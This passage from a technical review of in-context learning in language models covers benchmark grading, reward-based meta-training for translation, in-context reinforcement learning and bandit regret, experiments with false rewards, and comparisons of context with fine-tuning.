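Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, and many failed answers had more than one cause. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failed answers, misapplied it in 62% and broke a formatting instruction in 35%. Better models tended to ignore relevant material less often, but every model misapplied it in at least 60% of its failures. Reasoning for longer raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

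### All-or-nothing grading

To pass a CL-bench task, an answer must meet every one of the task's criteria. The average task has 16.6 criteria, and one has 114. GPT-5.1 grades the answers. People checked 100 of its judgements and found more than 90% of them correct.

The grading is strict enough to fail a response whose final answer is correct. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to use a table of an electron's positions to calculate the angle at which the electron entered a magnetic field. It correctly answered 27.0° but failed because it had not justified its assumption about the field's direction or stated the units of the columns. The task belongs to the discovery category, so the low scores there partly reflect mistakes in reporting.

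If a model meets each criterion independently with probability p, its chance of passing a task with k criteria is p^k. With 16.6 criteria, a modest increase in p from 90% to 95% more than doubles the pass rate, from 17% to 43%.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of all criteria and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If its failures were independent, it would have solved only about 1% of the tasks, so they must cluster in some tasks and be absent from others.

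Strict grading suits some kinds of work. In the records program, a batch of 40 changes with one out of order may attach an invoice to an account that does not exist. But a CL-bench score of 24% doesn't mean a model learned only 24% of the material.

### What models miss

Zhong and colleagues examined what these near-complete answers lacked. They distinguish an answer's content from the local rules about its form, procedure and required actions, which they call specifications. For example, a manual might require the warning "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever a log skips an event number. Finding the missing number is content, and printing that exact warning is a specification.

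Researchers classified 55% of CL-bench's criteria as specifications, 23% as content, and the rest as ambiguous. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, which was a specification in 75% of cases. The question alone suggested only 23% of the specifications, but the researchers could trace 96% to the question or its context. They conclude that models often fail because they miss requirements scattered through the text.

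However, GPT-5.1 met a larger share of the specification criteria (76.7%) than of the content criteria (73.4%). Specifications cause more failures largely because the test contains more of them.

A better reason to take the diagnosis seriously is that a remedy based on it worked. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the specifications in the context before it answered. It then wrote an answer with the list in view, checked the answer against each item and repaired any faults. They compared this procedure with several variants:

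| Procedure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 22.6% |
| Answer, then revise after general self-criticism | 22.7% |
| Use a list from a different task, without checking | 19.8% |
| Write the list after the answer, then check and repair | 23.7% |
| Write the list before the answer, without checking | 26.1% |
| Write the list before the answer, then check and repair | 28.1% |

The list from a different task serves the same purpose as the falsified log in the records example, because it has the same form but the wrong information. The model did worse with it than with no list. Twelve existing methods, including several that search the context for relevant passages, scored between 19.0% and 23.3%. The full procedure also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1% to 22.3%.

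Part of the gain may come from information about how CL-bench grades answers, because the prompts included sample lists based on other tasks. Without these lists, GPT-5.1 still solved 26.7% of the tasks.

GPT-5.1's own list of rules already covered, at least partly, 83% of the criteria it still failed after the full procedure, so most of the remaining failures came from not following rules it had already found.

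Results from Pei and colleagues suggest a similar gap between having a rule and using it. On Chintang, their step-by-step analyses raised the chrF score of Gemma 4 E4B, one of Google's smaller models, by 11.9 points over a plain list of the same rules.

Repairing an answer can also break parts that were right. In *ContextGuard*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on CL-bench and found that it missed no more than three criteria in 48% of the tasks it failed. They had the model mark which parts of its draft were correct, then revise only the others. Its score rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The researchers used a different grader from Dou and colleagues, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones.

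### Training a model to use reference material

None of these procedures changes the model's weights. Developers can also use a form of meta-training to help a model make better use of the material it is given.

Šnajdr and colleagues did this for translation. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on seven languages from published grammar books and four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few parallel sentences and, where available, two excerpts from a grammar. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a translation.

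They used reinforcement learning with chrF as the reward. For each prompt, the model produced several translations, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four attempts score 20, 30, 30 and 40, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last translation and the reasoning that led to it more likely, and makes the first less likely.

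For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on the correct translations, with the same material in its prompts. They tested both models on Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, none of which appeared in this training. The table gives chrF scores for translation from English, except in the Romansh column, which covers translation into German.

| Qwen3-4B | Romansh varieties used in training | Kalamang | Average of all five new languages |
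|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.1 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| Fine-tuned on correct translations | 60.2 | 28.6 | 9.2 |
| Trained with rewards | 51.6 | 34.6 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning worked best for languages in the training set but halved the average score on new ones. Without any reference material, the fine-tuned model still scored 46.4 on Romansh, so it had stored much of what it learned in its weights. The material lowered its scores on some new languages, including Guarani, where it scored 20.8 without the dictionary and sentences and 6.4 with them. A 3-billion-weight Llama model showed the same pattern, averaging 14 on the new languages before training, 9 after fine-tuning and 24 after training with rewards.

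One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." The fine-tuned model translated it as "Rustam wants to wash his hands", and the model trained with rewards translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

The reward may not explain the whole difference. Fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce finished translations, while reinforcement learning also let it practise reasoning about the material. The reward and the final test both used chrF, and no one rated the translations by hand, so some of the gain could come from habits that raise the score without making the meaning clearer.

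To see which material mattered, Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training with one part removed from both the training and test prompts. For English to Kalamang, removing the parallel sentences lowered the score by 7.3 points, nearly as much as removing the dictionary and far more than removing the grammar. For the Romansh varieties, the parallel sentences mattered much less than the dictionary, perhaps because the model had already learned much about Romansh during training.

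The small effect of grammar doesn't prove that the model cannot learn to use rules, because the excerpts may often have explained the wrong point. Software chose them by how much their text overlapped with the sentence. Pei and colleagues avoided this problem by providing only the rules that applied.

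## Learning from rewards in context

Šnajdr and colleagues used rewards to change a model's weights. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed and puts the rewards in the context, so the model has to infer from those rewards which of its earlier actions to repeat.

### Repeated attempts and regret

The model attempts one task several times. Each attempt, or episode, starts afresh, but the rules of the task stay the same. During episode e, the context contains

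(trajectory 1, reward 1), …, (trajectory e − 1, reward e − 1), episode e so far

For the records program, an episode could be one attempt to enter and seal a batch in a test copy, which the company then resets. The reward could be the share of records that arrive intact.

An agent that succeeds in the end may have wasted many attempts on the way. Regret measures this cost. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, define it after T episodes as

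regret = T·J* − E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T]

G₁ is the return, or total reward, of the first episode, G₂ is that of the second, and so on. J* is the average return of the best possible strategy, and E is the average over chance events. Regret is zero for an agent that follows the best strategy from the start, and grows by the same amount every episode for one that never improves.

Suppose the records program has two import commands, "load" and "feed". Load works 60% of the time and feed 80%, but the agent doesn't know this. A success earns a reward of 1, so each use of load adds 0.2 to the regret. If the agent starts out considering all success rates equally likely, its estimate for a command after s successes in n tries is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Five rounds might go like this:

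| Round | Command | Result | Estimate for load | Estimate for feed | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load | works | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | load | fails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | feed | works | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | feed | works | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | feed | fails | 1/2 | 3/5 | 0.4 |

The failure in round 5 adds no regret, because feed was still the better choice. The agent was lucky that load failed in round 2. If load had worked, its estimate would have risen to 3/4, and an agent that always picks the higher estimate would have used it again. Load's estimate would eventually settle near 60%, above the 50% estimate for feed, so the agent might never try feed. If it never did, its regret after 100 rounds would be 20.

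A good learner therefore has to explore, sometimes choosing an option that looks worse in order to find out more about it. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, and have standard methods for it. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) works out how high each option's success rate could plausibly be, given the evidence, and picks the option with the highest value. This favours options with few tries. Thompson sampling guesses each option's success rate at random, weighted by the evidence so far, and picks the option with the highest guess. After round 1 in the example, Thompson sampling would try feed with probability 1/3.

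### Networks trained on records of learning

A network can acquire such a method by imitating another learner. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks. They saved each complete learning history, with every observation, action and reward from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones. They then trained a single transformer to predict each action from the part of the history before it:

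loss = −Σₜ log p(actionₜ | history before t, observationₜ)

The original learner improves throughout its history, so to predict its next actions well, the transformer has to predict this improvement rather than just repeat the last episode. On a new task, the transformer starts with an empty context, fills it with its own actions and rewards, and gets better from episode to episode.

One test was Dark Room, a 9 by 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows its own position and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A harder version hides a key and a door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training but came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new. In a bandit problem with ten options, the rewards usually favoured odd-numbered options in training and even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer still did nearly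 as well as UCB, the algorithm whose histories it had learned from, so it had not just memorised which options were usually better in training.

Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on expert episodes alone, and in most environments it failed to improve through trial and error. The method needed a context long enough to hold two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. In these tests the transformer learned from fewer steps than the original algorithms did, although the originals eventually scored slightly higher.

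*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting the histories can require thousands of separate training runs. It also notes that the ability to learn in context is unstable and can fade as training continues.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer without using learning histories. It receives a current state and a set of interactions with a task; the interactions may be entirely random. It learns to predict the best action in that state, which the researchers know for the training tasks. The trained network explores even though nothing in its training demonstrates exploration.

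The two import commands show why. Suppose the training tasks are pairs of commands with random success rates. When load has worked once and feed is untried, load is the better command in two thirds of cases. A well-trained network therefore gives load a probability of 2/3 and feed 1/3. If software samples the command from these probabilities, the agent tries feed one time in three, as Thompson sampling would. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities move towards one command and exploration stops.

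In the general case, as *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes it, the network implicitly works out how probable each task is given the context, samples one, and takes the action that would be best in it. The first step is the same Bayesian inference that Xie and colleagues proposed for text. Lee and colleagues proved that the network's behavior is equivalent to this procedure, assuming that the network fits its training distribution perfectly and that the training is changed slightly for tasks that take several steps. Under these conditions, the upper limit on regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes double it. The limit is higher when the test tasks were rare in training. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this method as one case of a wider theory of training on an expert's actions.

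In experiments with five noisy options, the network's regret over 500 rounds matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues also tested it in a slightly larger Dark Room with 20 goals it had not seen in training. Given records of random wandering with an average total reward of 1.1, the network scored 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse with the same records because it had learned to improve somewhat on the behavior in its context, whereas Lee and colleagues' network had learned to go straight to the best action. The network can also be trained without knowing the best actions in advance. When the researchers took the target actions from agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the results were only slightly worse.

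### Training language models across episodes

Those networks were trained from scratch on one narrow family of tasks. Lin and colleagues instead started with Qwen3 language models and used meta-training to teach them to learn from repeated attempts. The training tasks were five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits. The model played the same instance three times in a row, with the earlier episodes still in its context. Its reward was the number of episodes it won, so using the first episode to gather information could increase the reward by helping it win later ones. As in Šnajdr and colleagues' work, the training favoured trajectories that scored above their group's average.

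The researchers then tested the models on two games that were not in the training set. In Maze, the agent can see only the four neighbouring squares and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it must guess a code of three different digits from 1 to 6, and after each guess it learns how many digits are correct and how many of those are in the right place. There are 120 possible codes and only three guesses per episode, but the code stays the same, so an agent that remembers the hints has nine guesses in all. The table gives success rates in the third episode for the model with 8 billion weights:

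| Qwen3-8B | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained with rewards for single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Trained with rewards across three episodes | 55% | 59% |

Mastermind gives the clearer evidence for training across episodes, because training on single episodes made the model worse at the game. In Maze, single-episode training accounted for 23 of the 33 points gained and most of the change in exploration. After failing the first episode, the original model visited an average of 1.6 new squares in the second. That average rose to 4.1 with single-episode training and 4.7 with training across episodes.

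The version with 14 billion weights matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average over the two games. Larger models gained mostly in the third episode and hardly at all in the first. However, to compare model sizes, the researchers picked the version of each model that scored highest in the third episode, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had stopped training at a fixed point. The short context window of 32,768 tokens limited them to three episodes, and the effect of more games and longer histories remains an open question.

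In both test games, the useful information is in the observations. The walls show where the path runs and the hints narrow down the code, while the reward indicates only whether the agent won. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn to use records of its own attempts, but is weaker evidence that it learns from the rewards.

### Learning from right and wrong guesses

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, studied models without any such training. They turned classification tests, including Banking-77, into a guessing game. In each round, the model receives a new customer message, picks a label, and gets feedback in words on whether it was right. It never sees the correct label after a mistake. The message, the guess and the feedback can go into the context for later rounds.

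The models learned little or nothing when the context held every earlier round. They learned well when the software kept only the correct guesses, provided that it also made the models vary their answers. It did this either by making their choice of tokens more random or by showing them a different random tenth of their correct guesses in each round. With the second method, Qwen2.5 7B went from 6.2% to 72.2% on Banking-77. It scored 86.2% when given as many correctly labelled examples as its context window could hold.

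Regret in this game is the total number of mistakes. Over 10,000 rounds of Banking-77, Llama 3.1 8B made 8,755 mistakes when it saw all its earlier rounds and 4,358 when it saw only the ones it had answered correctly.

The researchers also removed or inverted the feedback on Banking-77 and CLINC150, the test that Bertsch and colleagues call Clinic-150. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's final accuracy with the method that shows a random tenth of the stored rounds:

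| Rounds that could appear in the context | Banking-77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Only wrong guesses | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| All guesses, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All guesses, inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| All guesses, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Only correct guesses | 66.0% | 81.4% |

Here the model improved by about 14 points with no feedback, although Monea and colleagues call the gains without true feedback negligible. But the model was also using the feedback, because it scored 18 points higher on one test and 13 points higher on the other with true feedback than with inverted feedback, when the context contained the same kinds of material.

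Removing the wrong guesses added another 20 to 23 points. In this version, the software uses the reward to filter out wrong guesses, so the model receives what amounts to a list of correct examples. The model can then learn from these as it would in ordinary many-shot learning, except that nobody supplies the answers and it has to find them by guessing. Monea and colleagues conclude that models have trouble learning from mistakes unless, perhaps, they reason about them explicitly.

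In a harder version, the researchers gave the labels arbitrary numbered names, much as Pan and colleagues had done. With only correct guesses kept in context, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Banking-77 rose from 2.0% to 45.4%. Without feedback, the models did not improve on such labels. By the checks for acquisition, these results are better evidence of learning than those with meaningful labels.

### Learning from numerical scores

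Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, claimed more broadly that reinforcement learning emerges in language models during use, without special training. In their method, the model attempts the same task repeatedly. Each new prompt contains as many of the model's earlier answers and their numerical rewards as fit in the context window, along with an instruction. The instruction alternates between exploring, by writing something completely different, and exploiting, by trying to earn a higher reward. In another version, the model chooses between the two.

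One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 4, 6 and 8 give (6 − 4) × (4 + 8). GPT-4.1 played the game and also scored its own steps by whether 24 still looked reachable. The table shows how many of 100 problems each method solved. For the methods with repeated attempts, a problem counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right.

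| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| One long chain of reasoning | 47% |
| Reflexion: written reflections on earlier attempts | 44% |
| Self-Refine: written criticism of its own answers | 47% |
| Independent attempts | 49% |
| Answers and rewards in the context, model chooses the instruction | 84% |
| Answers and rewards in the context, alternating instructions | 90% |

The method also did best on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, where an agent might have to find water and boil it. With GPT-4.1 mini, the method's average best score was 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts. In creative writing, an automatic judge chose the method's texts over Reflexion's 59% of the time and over the best of the independent attempts 94% of the time. The advantage was less consistent with other models. On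 the mathematics competition AIME, Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode solved 80% of the problems with this method and 83% with Self-Refine.

Song and colleagues tested whether the rewards were responsible. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero and when they kept only the last three attempts in the context. A model that was only told to try something different, without rewards, also did much worse. But a reward of zero looks like a failure, so setting every reward to zero gives the model false information rather than none. The control without rewards also changed the instructions. None of these controls tests what happens when the rewards look normal but are wrong.

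Two further experiments test the role of the rewards more directly. In one, GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended, and had to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model's version contained. After 200 rounds the model reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Reflexion scored 0.46. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so the rewards were its only guide to their wording. But this measure does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts could account for some of the gain.

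In the other experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3 32B the same earlier texts with randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10, and measured how much attention each text received. Attention varied with the reward in 597 of the model's 2,048 attention heads, while about 100 would be expected by chance. Some of these heads attended more to texts with high rewards, and a larger number attended more to texts with low rewards. The rewards therefore affect the model's attention, but this alone does not show that they improve its next answer.

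### False rewards

Kwon and colleagues challenged this account in 2026. They studied the simplest version, in which the context holds raw attempts and their rewards, without summaries or advice. Their main experiments used Qwen3.5 9B on 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The last two are sets of Python problems, where an attempt is a complete program and its reward is the share of automatic tests it passes.

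They ran the same procedure with four kinds of reward:

- True rewards.
- Flipped rewards, which turn the best score into the worst and the worst into the best.
- Random rewards, drawn from the scores that actually occurred.
- No rewards, only the attempts.

If the model learns as reinforcement learning does, flipped rewards should lead it towards bad attempts and make it perform worse than a model with no memory. Random rewards don't reflect how good each attempt was, but they keep the prompt looking the same. Leaving the rewards out tests whether the attempts alone are enough.

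With true rewards, the model clearly beat independent attempts on all three benchmarks, which confirms that it improves with experience. But the other three conditions produced almost the same improvement. With flipped rewards, the model did slightly worse on the programming tasks, but its performance was still closer to that with true rewards than to that of independent attempts. This resembles Min and colleagues' earlier finding that random labels hardly reduce the benefit of examples.

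On MBPP+, true rewards beat random ones by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.2 to 9.8. On HumanEval+, they beat no rewards by 3.7 points, with an interval from −5.6 to 13.0. Both intervals include zero, so the experiment can't establish that true rewards help, but it also can't rule out a moderate, useful benefit.

In this first experiment, each condition built up its own attempts, so the contexts differed in more than the rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a fixed context. For each problem they collected five attempts and showed the same five in every condition, changing only the rewards. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming set, which gives 360 pairs of a model and a problem, and sorted the pairs into three groups:

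| Result with true rewards | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No better than without a context | 213 |
| Better than without a context, but no better than with random or flipped rewards | 133 |
| Better than without a context and than with both false kinds | 14 |

Only 14 of the 360 pairs, or 3.9%, were sensitive to the reward, and no model had more than two such problems in either set. But this count probably makes rewards look less useful than they are. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still beat both false kinds by chance in about a third of the 147 pairs where the contexts helped, or 49 pairs. The actual number is far lower, so ties were probably common, and a pair with a tie doesn't count as reward-sensitive. For example, a model that passes every test in all conditions can't show a benefit from true rewards. When attempts accumulated over many episodes, up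 to half of the improvements on MBPP+ counted as reward-sensitive.

### Repeating earlier attempts

Kwon and colleagues then examined how the model uses the attempts in its context. They gave Qwen3.5 9B ten attempts at a programming problem, had it write 500 new programs, and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten. Without any attempts in the context, 16.3% still matched, because the model tends to write similar programs each time. With the attempts but no rewards, 34.3% matched.

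To measure the effect of a single attempt, the researchers removed it from the context and calculated how much less probable it became:

effect of presence = log p(attempt | all ten attempts) − log p(attempt | the other nine)

They averaged this over the attempt's tokens. For the attempt with the lowest reward the effect was 0.416, which means that showing it made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average. They then added true rewards, and finally gave only the attempt in question a flipped reward:

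| Rewards shown | Worst attempt: effect of presence | Worst attempt: share of new programs | Best attempt: effect of presence | Best attempt: share of new programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
| True | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
| Flipped for this attempt | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

Every change is in the direction expected from reinforcement learning. The model is less likely to repeat the worst attempt when shown its true low reward, and more likely when shown a false high one. But the changes are small. The largest shift from the condition without rewards is 0.474 − 0.416 = 0.058, about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. Even when the context included the worst attempt's low reward, the model repeated that attempt more than three times as often as it did without a context.

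The 14% figure depends on which comparison is used. For the worst attempt, the difference between a true and a flipped reward is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of presence. The best attempt was almost twice as common with its true reward as with a flipped one, although both shares were low.

Other changes had much larger effects. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context, with its reward unchanged, raised the share of new programs that repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%, or to 14.9% according to the paper's appendix. Including five extra copies raised the share to 22.8%. But moving the worst attempt to the end hardly changed how often the model repeated it, so the model was not copying whatever came last. It may have recognised the better program from the code itself.

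Most efforts to discourage repetition had little effect. When the researchers marked all ten attempts as complete failures, the share of new programs that matched one of them fell only from 30.5% to about 27%. Telling the model not to imitate earlier failures left the share at 30%. An agent whose context is full of failed attempts at the records program may therefore keep repeating them, even when their rewards are accurate. Replacing the raw attempts with written reflections lowered the share to about 12%.

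Repetition alone does not explain why performance improves. Kwon and colleagues damaged the attempts, for example by shuffling the middle lines of a program, mixing lines from different programs, or inserting a random token so that the program could not run. On MBPP+, the average reward stayed between 0.24 and 0.25, about the same as with intact attempts. Using attempts at a different problem lowered it to 0.12. The researchers conclude that the attempts must be real attempts at the same task but need not be correct or in order. The evidence that the task must match comes mainly from programming. In ScienceWorld, attempts at another task gave almost the same score as the agent's own attempts, −43.0 against −42.2.

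### How far the challenge reaches

Kwon and colleagues limit their conclusion to contexts that contain raw attempts. Agents that turn their experience into lessons or reusable skills may behave differently. The study's open models have 4 to 9 billion weights. The others were smaller versions of commercial models, such as GPT-5 mini, whose sizes are not public, so none is known to have more than 100 billion weights. The detailed tests of repetition used only Qwen3.5 9B.

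How a model receives and uses rewards also seems to matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words from "failure" to "success", flipped rewards led to worse results than true ones. Monea and colleagues also gave feedback in words, which may partly explain why inverting it hurt performance more in their experiments. Both groups found that choosing attempts by their reward helps. In Kwon and colleagues' programming tests, a context with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than one with the lowest-scoring attempts.

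Most of the tests also gave Qwen3.5 9B little chance to reason about its rewards. In ScienceWorld, it had to reply with a single action and no explanation, and in programming it returned only code. When the researchers let it write a short thought first, the best attempt's share of new programs rose from 3.0% to 5.7% and the worst attempt's fell from 2.5% to 1.3%. Reasoning made the model more selective, though it might have judged the code itself and ignored the rewards.

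The most important gap concerns conflicts between the reward and the model's prior. A competent model can often recognize a wrong program without a reward, so the reward adds little information. The reward should matter more when good and bad attempts look equally plausible. With the records program, entering the account before the invoice looks right, and only the result shows that it is wrong. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conflicts of this kind. They expect rewards alone to be too weak to override a strong prior, but their experiments don't show this.

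Several of Song and colleagues' findings still hold. Models do improve as their attempts accumulate, and Kwon and colleagues reproduced this with true rewards. The high scores in the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld are still valid measurements of the whole method, including its instructions to explore and exploit. Both studies also found evidence that models take in the rewards, since Song and colleagues found attention heads that respond to them and Kwon and colleagues found small shifts in the right direction.

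The evidence does not show that rewards generally drive this improvement. Song and colleagues did see performance drop without proper rewards, and their larger models or different instructions may explain why Kwon and colleagues did not. But a model can improve in much the same way when its rewards are false, so improvement alone is not evidence of reinforcement learning. It is also doubtful that models learn from failures. Monea and colleagues got the best results by deleting the failures, and Kwon and colleagues found that low rewards did little to stop models from repeating them.

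The test with unseen abstracts remains Song and colleagues' best evidence for learning from rewards, because the model could not judge its attempts without the scores. Kwon and colleagues did not repeat it. Repeating the test with random scores and the length of the abstracts held constant would show how much of the rise to 0.59 came from the rewards.

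## Context compared with weight updates on the same material

If the company's staff write a manual for the records program, the company can put it in the agent's context or pay a developer to train a model on it. A fair comparison gives both methods the same text and tests them with the same questions. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Many-shot prompts did nearly as well as fine-tuning on classification, and a small fine-tuned translation model beat Gemini at translating into Kalamang but lost to it at translating into English. Those tests used public datasets or a different model for each method, so prior knowledge may have influenced the results.

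### Facts needed in a different form

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided this problem by using invented facts. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context. Then they checked whether the model gave a correct statement a higher probability than incorrect ones. Most of the correct statements followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

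One dataset, taken from earlier work, describes fictional celebrities. For example, the training text names Daphne Barrington and then describes her as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gives the description and asks the model to choose among four names. With all the training sentences in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The training text put some other celebrities' names after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model tended to choose those names regardless of the description.

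A model fine-tuned on "sealing a batch runs its changes in reverse order" might be unable to answer when asked which command reverses the order. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. The model would probably answer correctly if the same sentence were in its context.

Other datasets used invented words. One had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples, and tested the reverse of each statement. Another had 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Accuracy was higher in context than after fine-tuning on both datasets, though the gap was smaller for the comparisons than for the celebrities. The invented words may have made the context harder to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense considerably lowered accuracy in context.

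The richest dataset kept real relations among 110 categories of animals and objects but replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a made-up word. Its 2,200 short articles might state that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, meaning "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". Learning in context again did better than fine-tuning on reversals and inferences. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because longer contexts confused the model, so fine-tuning had more material to learn from. Both methods did poorly on categories about which the articles gave only one fact.

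Fine-tuning did enable the model to reverse some facts in this dataset. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which can help it infer that eagles are birds without reversing the original statement. The reversal curse therefore seems weaker for facts that belong to a connected body of knowledge.

Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve the training data. They put the documents in a model's context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set beat ordinary fine-tuning and often beat in-context learning too. The added sentences contained only consequences of the original facts, but fine-tuning now covered them directly, so the model didn't have to infer them.

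A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some inferences with the documents in context than after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers tested only this model and the larger one, both from 2024.

They also ran a preliminary test on a procedure instead of facts. They invented "derivatoids", which transform formulas by rules that resemble those of calculus. For example, 35ˣ · sin(x) becomes sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x). Context did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. As the number of examples grew, scores with context barely changed, while scores with fine-tuning kept improving.

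### New strings from the same grammar

Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on artificial languages whose sentences are strings of tokens, such as digits, that follow nested rules. The models received 1 to 1,024 sample strings, either in context or as training data, with no instructions.

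To test a model, the researchers took new correct strings and broke the grammar of each with a single edit. Their score, AUC, is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct string than to a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. The in-context comparison between models used at most 32 strings, because some models' context windows could hold no more. The average in-context score was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families and 0.59 for Llama 3. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning also scored higher for most models, and the gap widened as the number of strings increased. A few models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, scored nearly as well in context as they did after fine-tuning.

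In-context learning also depended more on which tokens the language used. Scores were lowest with tokens the models had rarely seen in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same. Petty and colleagues' results with unfamiliar scripts suggest a similar weakness.

Fine-tuning lost its advantage over in-context learning when the researchers changed one to five grammar rules after the learning stage. The two methods then performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

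These findings are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues, because the tests measure different abilities. Ghosh and colleagues mostly test whether a model recognises more strings like the ones it learned from, which is the kind of text that fine-tuning trains it to predict. Lampinen and colleagues test whether a model can use a fact in a form that the training text did not contain. The altered grammars are a separate case, because the sample strings gave no information about the changes, so neither method could have learned them.

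Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the earlier disagreement to unfair comparisons. Some studies gave the two methods different numbers of examples or models of different sizes, and one fine-tuned for only a single pass through the data. Their own study left out models with more than 13 billion weights and models trained to follow instructions, so it does not cover models like the leading ones of 2026.

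### Information in the context and information the model uses

In October 2026, Chlon and Huang derived limits on how much either method can gain. They measure the benefit of material in bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/16 without the material and 1/2 with it, the cost of the answer falls from 4 bits to 1, a saving of 3 bits. On average,

saving = information kept + prior repair − decoding loss

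The information kept is what the context or the trained weights retain that helps predict the answer. Prior repair is the correction that even uninformative examples can make to the model's prior. Decoding loss is the difference between the model's prediction and the best prediction possible from the information kept.

Suppose the manual contains 10 bits of information about a question and the prior repair is worth 1 bit. If the manual fits in the context window, the context keeps all 10 bits. A model with a decoding loss of 3 bits then saves 10 + 1 − 3 = 8. A fine-tuned model cannot save more than 11, because training on the manual cannot add information that the manual lacks. Its advantage is therefore at most 3 bits, which is the decoding loss in context:

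saving from fine-tuning − saving from context ≤ decoding loss in context

When the material fits in the context window and the model retains it, any advantage of fine-tuning shows how badly the model uses its context. Chlon and Huang measured this advantage in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, using Shakespeare passages that fit in its window. On new passages, fine-tuning saved 0.35 to 0.55 more bits per token than putting the same material in context, making each correct token about 1.3 to 1.5 times as probable on average. GPT-2's decoding loss must therefore have been at least that large.

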